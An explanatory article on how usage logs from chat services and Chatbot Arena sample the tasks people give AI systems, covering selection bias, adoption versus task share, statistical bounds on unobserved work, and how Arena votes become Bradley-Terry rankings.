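# Real-world usage logs as a sample of the tasks given to AI systems

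## What usage logs are and why they are used as a sample of tasks

A usage log is a record of the requests that people or programs sent to an AI system in public use, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Some logs contain the full text of every exchange, while others contain only a vote or a count. Researchers and AI companies study them to learn what people use AI for, which occupations use it and how often it does what people ask. For these purposes, logs are an alternative to benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems that developers usually use to measure their systems.

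Usage logs and benchmarks are both samples of tasks. Nobody can try an AI system on everything a person might want done, so a claim such as "AI can do most office work" rests on the much smaller number of tasks that somebody did try. The target population is the full set of tasks a researcher wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all the work tasks in an economy. The sample is the part of that population the researcher observes. If tasks enter the sample for reasons connected with what the researcher is measuring, the result will be skewed in one direction, and collecting more tasks the same way will not correct it. Statisticians call this selection bias. For example, a teacher who graded a class only on the questions that pupils volunteered to answer would probably overestimate how much the class knew.

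### Benchmarks as a hand-picked sample

For practical reasons, people who build benchmarks want tasks that they can describe completely, give to every system in the same form, and grade the same way each time, preferably with a program. Fixing a software bug fits well because automatic tests show whether the fix worked, while persuading a reluctant supplier to reopen a contract meets none of these requirements.

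*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this skews the sample. The study covered 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser), with 72,342 tasks in all. A language model matched a large subset of the tasks to the kinds of work that people do in the United States. Two human annotators checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was close to 90%. The tasks fell overwhelmingly under computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%.

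Benchmark developers pass over management and law, even though Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. These figures rule out the most obvious explanation for the gap, that too much of the work happens away from a computer. Wang and colleagues instead attribute it to convenience, with developers choosing areas where instructions are easy to specify and results are easy to verify. They inferred this from the pattern and did not ask the developers. Having more tasks does not guarantee broader coverage. WebShop, a simulated online store, has 12,251 tasks and touches 8.7% of the domains of work, while GDPval, a collection of professional assignments, has 220 tasks and touches 47.8%.

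Developers train agents on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, so high scores on software repair may be weak evidence of an agent's ability in contract law.

### What logs offer instead

A log contains requests that no benchmark author would have thought to include, and keeps them in the untidy form in which people typed them. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a public log whose users were often vague, mixed languages and changed the subject halfway through a conversation. One user wrote only that they were buying a junkyard car that had not run since 1975, without saying what they wanted from the AI. About 41% of the conversations went beyond a single exchange.

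Logs can also be used to check benchmarks. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) took the 100 most common tasks in a dataset of more than four million prompts to Claude, which made up just over half of all recorded use. They sorted these tasks into six categories, including summarizing, reviewing somebody's work and finding information, and identified a well-matched benchmark for four of the six. This is a sensible guide to what current users need. It is a weaker guide to what AI can do across all work, because the six categories came from tasks that an earlier study had rated as well suited to ChatGPT, and the prompts came from people who had already decided to ask Claude.

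Logs differ a good deal in what they record. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed AI models, and votes for the better one. Its operators use the votes to rank the models. Each vote records which answer the visitor preferred, but not whether either answer was correct or useful to the visitor.

The AI companies hold much larger logs, which they cannot publish without exposing their users. Instead they have language models sort the conversations by topic or task, and they publish totals:

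- Anthropic began its Economic Index with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), most of whose analyses drew on a million Claude conversations from one week in December 2024.
- At OpenAI, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations with a product that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted by July 2025.
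- At Microsoft, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, matched 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot to the activities that make up different occupations.
- Google's version is the largest: Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, drew on 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026.

Outsiders see only the categories and totals that the company chose to publish. To read the conversations themselves, they need released collections, the best known of which is WildChat. Zhao and colleagues gathered just over a million conversations for it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. A similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected through Chatbot Arena and an earlier demonstration site.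 *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that it includes little information about the circumstances of each conversation.

WildChat's openness has drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues offered their service on Hugging Face, a site for software developers, and thought that most of their users probably came from the IT world. They also suspected that anonymity drew people with requests they would not make under their own names. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) repeats on WildChat an analysis of Bing Copilot conversations that could not be released. It excludes WildChat data from September 2024 onward because the later additions contain large spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic.

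Different services attract different users, who bring different tasks. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, coding made up 6.7% of opening requests, even though the service's users are supposedly connected to IT. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations on Claude's website in November 2025. The categories do not match exactly and the dates are two years apart, but a gap this large is a reason not to treat a single log as representative of AI use in general.

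### Chat products, APIs and agents

Companies offer the same model in more than one way, and this affects what the log contains. In a chat product, such as the website Claude.ai, a person types each request. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers without anyone typing. A firm can write one instruction for sorting incoming mail and have its program send it thousands of times a day, and each time counts as a request.

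Appel and colleagues classed 74% of Claude's API traffic as work, compared with 46% of conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic had reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through the API was automation, in which the user hands the task over to Claude, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Anthropic also receives API requests individually, with nothing linking them, so an analyst sees one question and one answer where a chat log might show an hour of back-and-forth.

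Agents have since made it less clear what counts as a conversation. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the June edition of its index that "chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI." For example, when people used Claude to write a blog post, the median conversation in its chat and office products had 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, a tool that carries out long tasks largely by itself, had a single human prompt. Counting prompts would therefore show far more AI use in the chat and office products than in Claude Code, for much the same piece of writing.

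Coverage also differs between companies. Google's sample includes the Gemini app, the AI Mode of its search engine and the unpaid part of its API. It excludes the content of paid API requests, so Iscenko and colleagues warn that it may under-represent professional use by large firms.

### From requests to tasks

To compare a log with the work people do, researchers need a list of that work. Most use O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. For instance, one task of accountants is preparing adjusting journal entries. O\*NET also lists activities that different occupations share, at several levels of detail. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,040 detailed activities and groups them into 332 intermediate ones, then 37 broader ones, and finally 9.

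How complete a log looks can depend on how detailed the categories are. A single request about editing a letter covers one of the 9 broad categories but leaves nearly all of the 2,040 detailed ones empty. Whether the work is divided by domain or by skill also matters. The 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined cover only 56.5% of the domains of work but 85.4% of the skills, because a skill such as getting information is used in almost every job.

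Given such a list, there are two ways to measure how much people use AI for a task. The adoption rate is the share of people who do the task that use AI for it. The task share is the fraction of all logged requests (or conversations, or reported uses) that fall under the task. Suppose that 100 actuaries check a certain estimate once a month and 90 of them use AI for it, while 10,000 office workers write emails and 1,000 of them have an AI draft one every working day. The adoption rate is 90% for the estimate and 10% for the emails, but the emails have a much larger task share because they add about 20,000 requests a month to the log, while the estimate adds 90.

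A usage log can show each task's share of AI use but not its adoption rate, because the log has no information about people who do the task without AI, as Bick and colleagues point out. They used a survey to measure adoption rates instead. They showed workers up to ten important activities of their occupation, asked which ones they did, and then asked which of those they used AI for.

Figures that sound alike can therefore describe different populations. TechInformed, a trade publication, compared a later OpenAI study of organizations with a US survey of firms. In the OpenAI study, more than half of active users did documentation or technical writing with ChatGPT at least once in a week. In the survey, nearly 60% of the firms that used AI used it in only one to three business functions. Both figures can be true because the first describes people who already use ChatGPT and the second describes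 firms.

### Tasks that users choose

The companies that publish these analyses acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that users choose which tasks to give the AI. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its January summary of the index that "users bring tasks to Claude that they're more confident will work," and gave this as one reason why Claude seemed to manage much longer tasks in the logs than in a test with a fixed set of tasks.

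Appel and colleagues explain the reasoning more cautiously in their full report. If users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, the success rate in the log will overstate what Claude could do across all possible tasks. But users also consider how much work it would take to set a problem up for Claude and how much time they would save if it worked. Someone may not give Claude a task it would do well because explaining the task would take longer than doing it.

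In Google's July 2026 statement, Iscenko and colleagues list as a limitation that their data reflects how people currently use AI, not "the full universe of tasks" they could bring to it. The data also leaves out people who have not taken up AI. Admitting that the sample is incomplete is weaker than Anthropic's admission that its own sample probably leans toward success. Google could hardly have detected such a lean, because Iscenko and colleagues did not measure whether conversations achieved what users wanted.

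Anyone who wants to use logs as evidence about AI capability has three questions to answer.

To find out which tasks are missing from a usage log, one needs a list of tasks drawn up independently of the log. Anthropic compares two measures. Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in principle do or speed up, and observed exposure is the share that already appears in usage logs.

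Tasks can be missing from usage logs for different reasons. A payroll clerk who doesn't ask an AI to reconcile the month's payments may have tried it once and got wrong figures. Her employer may forbid her to paste salaries into a chat window. Or she may never have thought of it, though the AI would have done the job well. The task is missing from the log in each case, but only the wrong figures would be evidence that the AI does it badly.

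How well the success rate in the log represents payroll work as a whole depends on why clerks keep some tasks back. If they keep back mainly the work that AI gets wrong, the rate is too high. It may be about right for the missing work too if they are following their employers' rules. Nobody can correct the figure without some idea of why those tasks are missing.

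## How a task gets into a log: the theory of selection

A payroll clerk who never gives an AI her monthly reconciliation leaves no record of that decision in the usage log. We can see how such gaps affect the log's figures by following a task from the moment somebody has to do it to the moment an analyst counts it.

### What a log counts

Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as a product:

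chats about a task = (task's share of all work) × (adoption rate) × (chats per instance)

An instance is one occasion when somebody does the task, such as one month's reconciliation. Multiplying the product by the total number of instances in the economy would give a count. The formula assumes that people who use AI for a task use it every time, so the adoption rate is also the share of instances that go to the AI.

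Office emails outnumbered the actuaries' estimates in the earlier example because emails are far more common. Differences in chats per instance can mislead in the same way. Suppose that writing job advertisements and answering customer complaints are equally common. Half the people who write advertisements use AI, with one chat each time. A quarter of those who answer complaints use it, with four chats each time. Complaints then produce twice as many chats as advertisements, although their adoption rate is half as high. A ranking of tasks by share of chats would match a ranking by adoption rate only by luck, or if every task were equally common and took the same number of chats.

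The number of chats per instance also depends on what the analyst counts as a chat. OpenAI's researchers counted each message, while Anthropic's counted whole conversations. A task that takes many messages therefore weighs more in OpenAI's figures, where Bick and colleagues expect the distortion to matter most.

An outside estimate of how common each task is would solve part of the problem. If all tasks take the same number of chats, dividing a task's share of chats by its share of work gives its adoption rate relative to the average. A task with 6% of the chats and 2% of the work has three times the average adoption rate. Its actual rate could be 30% or 90%, depending on the average, which can't be calculated from the log. Estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy have the same limitation. Bick and colleagues show that an economist can combine task shares with the productivity gain on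 each task, but must then multiply by the overall adoption rate, which has to come from another source.

### When a worker uses AI

To explain the adoption rate, Bick and colleagues propose that a worker uses AI for a task when the gain in productivity outweighs the burden of using it. Part of that burden comes with the task and falls on everyone who does it, for instance because the work involves sensitive information or takes a lot of experimenting before the AI helps. Another part depends on the worker's skills, beliefs, preferences and experience. The rest depends on the particular pairing of worker and task, since one person may find AI easy to use for coding and awkward for brainstorming while a colleague finds the reverse.

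Suppose the AI would do the reconciliation equally well for the payroll clerk and a colleague, saving either of them 30 minutes of work. Preparing the files takes anyone 15 minutes. The clerk has never used the AI and would need another 20 minutes to learn how. That makes 35 minutes, more than she would save, so she does the work by hand. Her colleague already uses AI for other things and would need only 5 minutes to learn, or 20 in total, so he hands the task over.

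The adoption rate is then the share of workers whose adoption cost is lower than the gain. It can rise because the AI improves, an employer lifts a restriction, or workers gain experience. Bick and colleagues found survey evidence consistent with experience on one task making people readier to use AI for others. So a task's first appearance in a log is weak evidence that the AI has just learned to do it.

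The rule treats the gain as known, but workers have to guess it in advance. Bick and colleagues count these beliefs among the personal costs, which is enough for their purposes. In a study of AI's abilities based on a log, the guess deserves separate treatment because it connects a task's presence in the log with the AI's success at it. Selection on expected success is the tendency of users to bring an AI the tasks they already think it can do. The log therefore fills up with tasks the AI has a reputation for doing well, and it actually does them well only to the extent that users guess accurately. A worker who wrongly expects failure never makes the attempt that would correct her.

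### How selection skews the success rate

The success rate in a log is success on attempted tasks, the ones that users chose to bring. To see how far it can stray from the rate over all tasks, take an office with three kinds of work:

| Task | Share of all work | Adoption rate | AI's success rate | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 30% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Analyzing spreadsheets | 30% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
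| Reconciling payroll | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Every instance takes one chat, and the AI would do as well on the letters and spreadsheets that people don't give it as on those they do. Letters make up three quarters of the log, so the success rate in the log is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60%, or 82.5%. Over all the office's work, the success rate would be 53%.

A short formula gives the size of the error. The success rate in the log is the average of adoption multiplied by success, taken over all the work, divided by average adoption. The covariance of two quantities, which measures how far they rise and fall together, equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Putting these together:

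success in the log − success over all tasks = Cov(adoption, success) / average adoption

In the office, the covariance between adoption and success is 0.0708 and average adoption is 0.24. Dividing the covariance by average adoption gives 0.295, which is the 29.5-point gap between the log's success rate of 82.5% and the rate of 53% across all tasks. The covariance is positive, and the log's success rate too high, when people use AI more for the tasks it does well. The rate is too low when they use it more for the tasks it does badly. If adoption and success are uncorrelated, the log's success rate is correct even though most of the work is missing from the log.

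Now suppose the AI would get 90% of payroll reconciliations right instead of 20%. Its success rate over all the office's work would rise from 53% to 81%, but the success rate in the log would stay at 82.5%, because nobody in the office gives payroll to the AI. An analyst who sees only the log can't tell whether the AI would fail at nearly half of the office's work or about a fifth of it.

Meng (2018) derived the formula for samples of any kind in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, and described it as a trivial variation on a result that Hartley and Ross published in 1954. It requires no assumption about how the sample came about, but the recorded values must be correct, which is hard to ensure for "success" in a chat log. When tasks take different numbers of chats, the same formula holds with adoption multiplied by chats per instance. If each spreadsheet in the office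 took three chats instead of one, letters and spreadsheets would each fill half the log and its success rate would drop to 75%, even though the AI did each task as well as before.

Meng also splits the error into three factors: the correlation between a case's value and its chance of entering the sample, a term that depends on the fraction of the population in the sample, and how much the values vary. The number of records affects the error only through that fraction. Suppose that 1% of all task instances pass through one company's chat product, that the AI would succeed at half of all instances, and that the correlation between entering the log and succeeding is 0.05. The success rate in the log is then about 75%, which is 25 percentage points too high. Reading a million of those conversations instead of a thousand makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce this error.

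From a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it in the survey. Even a correlation that small would make answers from 2.3 million people no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two large online surveys with official counts of first doses of COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021, the survey with about 75,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 14 percentage points, and the one with about 250,000 overestimated it by 17.

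The vaccine researchers could detect the error because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted the doses, but nobody has measured how often AI would succeed across all the work in an economy.

### Bounds on the missing work

Even without such a count, we can put bounds on the AI's success rate over all tasks. In the office, people attempt 24% of the work with AI and succeed at 82.5% of what they attempt, so successful attempts make up 19.8% of all the work. If people also tried the AI on the remaining 76%, it might fail at all of it or succeed at all of it, so the overall success rate lies between 19.8% and 95.8%.

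This range for the success rate narrows to between 45% and 85% if we assume that the letters and spreadsheets people do themselves resemble the ones they give to an AI system, because only payroll is then unknown. The assumption may well be false, for example if people write the most delicate letters themselves.

The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind in the 1980s. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988), he showed that for a yes-or-no outcome, the distance between the lower and upper bound equals the share of cases whose outcome the researcher did not observe. His example came from a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. In December 1985 researchers interviewed 106 homeless men, and six months later they could find only 64 of them, of whom 21 had homes. The rate for all 106 was therefore between 20%, if none of the missing 42 had found a home, and 59%, if all of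 them had. Assuming that the missing men resembled the others gives a single figure of 33%, but a man who has moved into a flat and a man who has left town are both hard to find, and it isn't obvious which is more common.

Statisticians call that assumption "missing at random". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that it is rarely credible for data that researchers merely observe. For a usage log, it would mean that the AI does just as well on the tasks people never give it as on the tasks they do, which is hard to believe if people choose tasks partly by what they expect the AI to do well. Manski describes a trade-off in which stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe.

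Critics usually object that such bounds are too wide to be useful, and William Cochran, one of the statisticians who first suggested a version of them for surveys in the 1950s, later came to agree. A range from 19.8% to 95.8% does little to help an office decide whether to buy an AI subscription, but it accurately describes what the office knows and shows where a test would help most. Trying the AI on a random selection of payroll reconciliations would narrow the range more than any further study of letters.

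A log alone doesn't provide even these bounds. The Minneapolis researchers knew that 42 men were missing because they had started with a list of 106. An AI company has only the equivalent of the other 64, and must estimate the size of the missing part using surveys or employment statistics.

The same lack limits a well-known correction from Heckman's *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979, reprinted in 2013), which treated selection as an omitted-variable problem. Wages are the classic application, since only people with jobs have a wage to record, and whatever makes someone likely to take a job may also affect what it pays. The researcher first estimates how likely each person is to be in the sample, then adds a term based on that likelihood when estimating the outcome. For AI use, the first stage would require data on tasks that people did both with and without AI. It would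 also help to have something that affects whether workers try the AI but not whether it succeeds, such as an employer's decision to pay for subscriptions. For a task that nobody has tried with AI, researchers would still have to assume that the pattern among other tasks applies. Manski offered the bounds as an alternative for researchers unwilling to assume that much.

### Selective labels and the limits of reweighting

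Computer scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to compare algorithms with judges. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. Researchers can learn whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases the defendant. If an algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge kept in jail, there is no outcome to check the recommendation against.

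*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a small-loan company that wanted to know whether an AI could improve on its loan officers. If the AI would have refused a loan that an officer granted, the company could check the repayment record to see which decision was right. It had no such record for loans that officers had refused, so it couldn't tell whether the AI would have been right to grant them. The company could therefore evaluate a stricter policy than its own but not a more generous one.

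Usage logs are lopsided in the same way. A firm deciding whether to stop using AI for some tasks can look up how those tasks have gone, but it has no record to consult when deciding whether to extend AI to new ones, which is usually the more interesting question. In one way the firm is worse off than the lender, which still has the applications it refused and can run the AI on them, whereas no log contains even a description of the payroll clerk's unattempted reconciliation.

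Differences between decision-makers help a little. D'Amour explains a method, due to Ben-Michael and colleagues, that narrows the bounds on an AI's performance by pooling the records of two groups of officers who decide differently, since each group's records include some outcomes missing from the other's. Likewise, if one firm forbids AI for payroll and a similar firm allows it, the second firm's log contains some of what is missing from the first's. This comparison works only if some firm permits the task and the AI would do equally well on both firms' payrolls.

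Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by reweighting it. If a poll reached too few young people, each young respondent counts for more. In the office, letters and spreadsheets make up equal amounts of work, but letters fill three quarters of the log. Weighting the two equally would lower the success rate from 82.5% to 75%. Reweighting can't correct for the missing payroll work, which is 40% of the total, because the log contains no payroll tasks to weight. The corrected figure would be 75% whether the AI would succeed at 20% of payroll reconciliations or at 90%.

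*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) makes a similar point about bail and medical diagnosis. Standard corrections for selection often fail in these settings, even when researchers can see everything the experts saw. If judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, researchers have no released defendants of that kind from whom to estimate what the others would have done. The paper suggests using the experts' judgment to fill in some of the missing outcomes, which is reasonable where experts have good grounds for agreeing. For AI use, this would mean assuming that the AI cannot do the tasks nobody brings to it, when the researcher is trying to find out whether it can.

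Reweighting can correct for the mix of occupations. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that food preparation workers hold 8.8% of US jobs but account for only 0.7% of the conversations in Anthropic's data. They rescaled each occupation from its share of conversations to its share of employment. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replaced statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries at the top of the list of occupations most exposed to AI. The statistical link between an occupation's exposure and its employment after the release of ChatGPT also shrank, by 93% with a measure based on Anthropic's data and by 42% with one based on data from Microsoft Copilot, whose users are closer to the general workforce.

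This reweighting does not correct for the selection of tasks within each occupation. Yin and Ogut note that no representative source records how workers divide their time among the tasks these logs use, so nobody can calculate the weights for that correction. They treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range containing the true value, which assumes that selection within occupations shifts the estimate in the same direction as selection between them. If cashiers rarely use a chat product but bring it their hardest problems when they do, the true value could lie outside the range.

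### Why a task may be absent

The adoption rule allows for a zero in the log with almost any level of ability behind it. Apart from the AI doing a task badly, there are at least six reasons why nobody brings it:

- Some tasks have no way into a chat window. None of the workers whom Bick and colleagues surveyed used AI to drive trucks or to collect specimens from patients. A few office tasks are in a similar position because the AI cannot reach the company's own records.
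- Rules may keep AI out of a task. A doctor who prescribes a treatment, or an official who checks a document for compliance, is answerable for the result and may not be free to delegate it.
- The information may be confidential. Managers may not want patients' records on another company's servers. Bick and colleagues suggest that AI products which comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, could raise adoption here, without any improvement in the model.
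- Using AI may cost too much for what it saves. Besides the price, somebody has to explain the task and check the answer, and in some offices rearrange the work around the new tool. For a job that takes two minutes by hand, this is seldom worth it.
- People have habits. Someone who has done the reconciliation the same way for ten years may never have considered another.
- The service may have no users who do the task. Yin and Ogut point out that prices, new products and contracts with large firms all affect which occupations a platform reaches. The early OpenAI and Anthropic studies also left out accounts that employers provide.

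The first of these counts as a weakness of AI if the target population is all work, because an AI that cannot drive a truck has failed at truck driving, but the task is irrelevant to a claim about work on a computer. The other five are barriers to use, or signs that nobody has tried using AI for the task.

Barriers can still skew the success rate. Employers have most reason to forbid AI where mistakes would be serious, and that work may also be harder than the rest. If it is, a ban would raise the success rate in the log even if employees never considered whether the AI could do the task.

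An AI's failure at a task is hard to recognize in a log. If clerks try an AI on payroll, get wrong figures and give up, the failed attempts appear only in the weeks when they made them. An analyst who samples a later week finds no payroll tasks, just as if the clerks had never tried. The analyst could tell the two cases apart only with logs that go back to those attempts.

### When the log makes AI look worse

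People tend to give AI tasks they expect it to do well, which suggests that logs overstate what AI can do. Other motives have the opposite effect. Most importantly, people ask for help with things they cannot do themselves.

A worker gains from AI when it improves on what she would do alone, regardless of its absolute quality. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found only a weak relationship between standard measures of AI exposure and the AI use that German employees reported. They instead explain adoption by comparative advantage, which weighs the AI's productivity and the cost of using it against the worker's own productivity and wage. They report that an index built this way accounts for 60% of the variation in AI adoption between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. Part of the better fit arises because they inferred the costs of using AI from adoption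 itself.

If people choose what to bring to AI by comparative advantage, easy tasks may be rare in logs because people do them without help. For example, half of a technician's work might be writing routine notes, which the AI would get right 95% of the time, and the other half diagnosing unfamiliar faults, which it would get right 55% of the time. If the technician uses AI for only 10% of the notes but 40% of the faults, the success rate in the log is 63%, compared with 75% over all the work. The covariance between use and success is negative here, so the log understates the success rate instead of overstating it.

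Some people give an AI tasks to test it. They may choose a puzzle because they have heard that language models fail it, or a question from their own field that they expect the AI to get wrong. This is selection on expected failure, and a log with many such users would contain more hard problems than ordinary work does.

Repeated attempts also increase the share of failures in a log, because a user who gets a bad answer may try again in a new conversation. Suppose an AI succeeds at half of all tasks. If each failed task produces three unsuccessful conversations and each successful task produces one successful conversation, only a quarter of the conversations in the log will be successful.

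Anthropic's statement that users bring tasks they are more confident will work therefore describes one of several forces, though it may well be the strongest in Claude's logs. Whether a log overstates or understates the AI's success rate is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a service that attracts people who want to test AI and one that office workers use for their correspondence. In the office with the payroll, where nobody tried the AI on reconciliations, the log's 82.5% is too high if the AI would get fewer than about 94% of them right, and too low if it would get more.

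## Chatbot Arena: prompts and votes from volunteers

Unlike most usage logs, Chatbot Arena's log includes users' judgments of the answers they received, because people go to the site to compare AI models and vote on their answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023. It later became LMArena, and in January 2026 it became Arena. It then had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By June it had more than 10 million, and Arena (2026) reported totals of over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes.

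### How votes become scores

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the procedure:

1. A visitor types a request of their own choosing.
2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled only "Model A" and "Model B".
3. The visitor reads the answers and can continue the conversation with both models.
4. The visitor votes by pressing a button. Two of the buttons pick a winner, a third declares a tie, and the fourth, "both are bad", rejects both answers.
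5. The site reveals the models' names.

Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing votes. The site also picks the models, so visitors can't save their coding problems for the model with the best reputation for coding, and models on the site at the same time get much the same mix of requests. This makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't affect which requests people bring to the site.

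Many conversations end without a vote, so the ranking depends only on the requests that people chose to judge. Arena has recorded fewer than one vote for every eight conversations, partly because visitors can also chat with a model they choose. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations with web-searching models and 12,652 votes, about one vote for every two conversations.

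To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each AI model *i* a positive number πᵢ for its strength and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1. A should then beat B in 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, of their contests, and B should beat C in 67%. A should beat C in 86%, even if no one has compared the two. In practice, a program starts from the votes and finds the strengths that make them most likely. The published scores are logarithms of these strengths on the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The gap between two models with strengths πᵢ and πⱼ is 400 × log₁₀(πᵢ/πⱼ), so A leads B by 191 points and C by 311.

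The scores are purely relative. Multiplying every strength by ten would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the operators have to set the scale themselves. In its July 2025 analysis, LMArena set one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and scored the others relative to it. A score of 1,450 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular share of tasks done well.

For the same reason, a task that every model fails hardly affects the ranking. When calculating their ratings, Chen and colleagues count both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times. On 900 requests for letters, A wins 540 votes and B wins 360, which alone would give A a lead of 70 points. The other 100 requests are payroll reconciliations that both models get wrong, and all 100 visitors vote "both are bad". A ends up with 590 wins out of 1,000, and its lead shrinks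 to 63 points. The lead would also be 63 points if both models had done every reconciliation perfectly and the visitors had called each one a tie.

The mix of requests matters more when models have different strengths. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated a model that beats a rival 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% of the time on another. The model wins 76% of all contests if the first type makes up four fifths of the requests, but only 34% if it makes up one fifth, so the ranking reverses even though neither model has changed. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models they tracked had almost stopped appearing in contests by spring 2025. The scores of those models mostly reflect what people were asking when the models still appeared regularly.

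Looking up how models compare on a particular task is also hard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page, which describes 128,287 Arena contests among 53 models, notes that visitors' prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. For a typical prompt, the log contains one person's judgment between two answers.

### What visitors ask

Many votes on the same prompt are evidence about only that prompt, so it matters how often visitors repeat each other. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 contests from May to December 2024. The analysts used a program to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, and set the cutoff for a duplicate after reading examples. About 75% of each day's prompts were not similar to any prompt from an earlier day, and fewer than 1% were similar to questions in popular benchmarks.

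Many of the repeats were greetings, with some version of "hi" making up 2.1% of all prompts. Others came from people who submitted the same request several times in one day to see more models answer it. Still others were stock puzzles that visitors had found most models got wrong, such as how many r's are in "strawberry" or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Users choose these puzzles because they expect the AI to fail. People try them on new models, and the share of fresh prompts dropped in the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

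The operators try to limit the effect of repetition. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), from LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, describes a deduplication procedure that removed about 8.6% of the votes. But a high share of fresh prompts doesn't guarantee a wide range of tasks. If 2,000 people each ask for a different Python function, every prompt is fresh, but they all belong to one small area of programming. Singh and colleagues cite a released set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

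In July 2025 LMArena published 140,000 conversations collected since mid-April. Users of its redesigned site wrote in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half of the prompts were in English. About a third of the prompts counted as "hard", and the shares of hard prompts and coding prompts had both risen substantially.

Such trends can also reflect changes in how prompts are labeled. In the same release, prompts that test whether a model follows detailed instructions appeared to become much less common. LMArena attributes most of the drop to a switch to a stricter language model for labeling prompts, so visitors may have been asking for the same things as before.

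LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, from November 2025, divides the prompts in more detail. A prompt is "hard" if it meets at least six of seven criteria, which include specificity, complexity and real-world applicability. It is "expert" if a language model classifies it as probably written by someone with expertise in the field. A second language model assigns each prompt to zero or more of 23 occupational fields.

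| Category | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard | about a third |
| Expert | 5.5% |
| Both hard and expert | 3.8% |
| Software and IT services | about 28% |
| Writing, literature and language | about 25% |
| Life, physical and social science | about 17% |

Far fewer than 28% of US workers have computing jobs, so software is heavily overrepresented, even allowing for differences between the categories. By contrast, LMArena started from the US government's list of occupations and dropped some fields, including the military, because they had too few prompts. Soldiers may not visit the site, or may not be allowed to describe their work on it.

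Arena labels a prompt "expert" based on its wording, and nobody checks who wrote it. However, Arena (2026) tells users in its help pages that the expert leaderboard covers prompts "created by expert contributors". One published example asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. Either a mathematician or a student studying for an exam could have written it.

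Even so, the label identifies prompts on which models differ. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level on general prompts in December 2025, with 1,460 and 1,465 points. On expert prompts, Claude had 1,545 and Grok 1,440. A 105-point lead means winning about 65% of contests, but expert prompts are too rare to affect the overall ranking much. LMArena attributes the gap to experts' higher standards, but the difficulty of the questions could explain it just as well, since no one compared how experts and other people judge the same answers.

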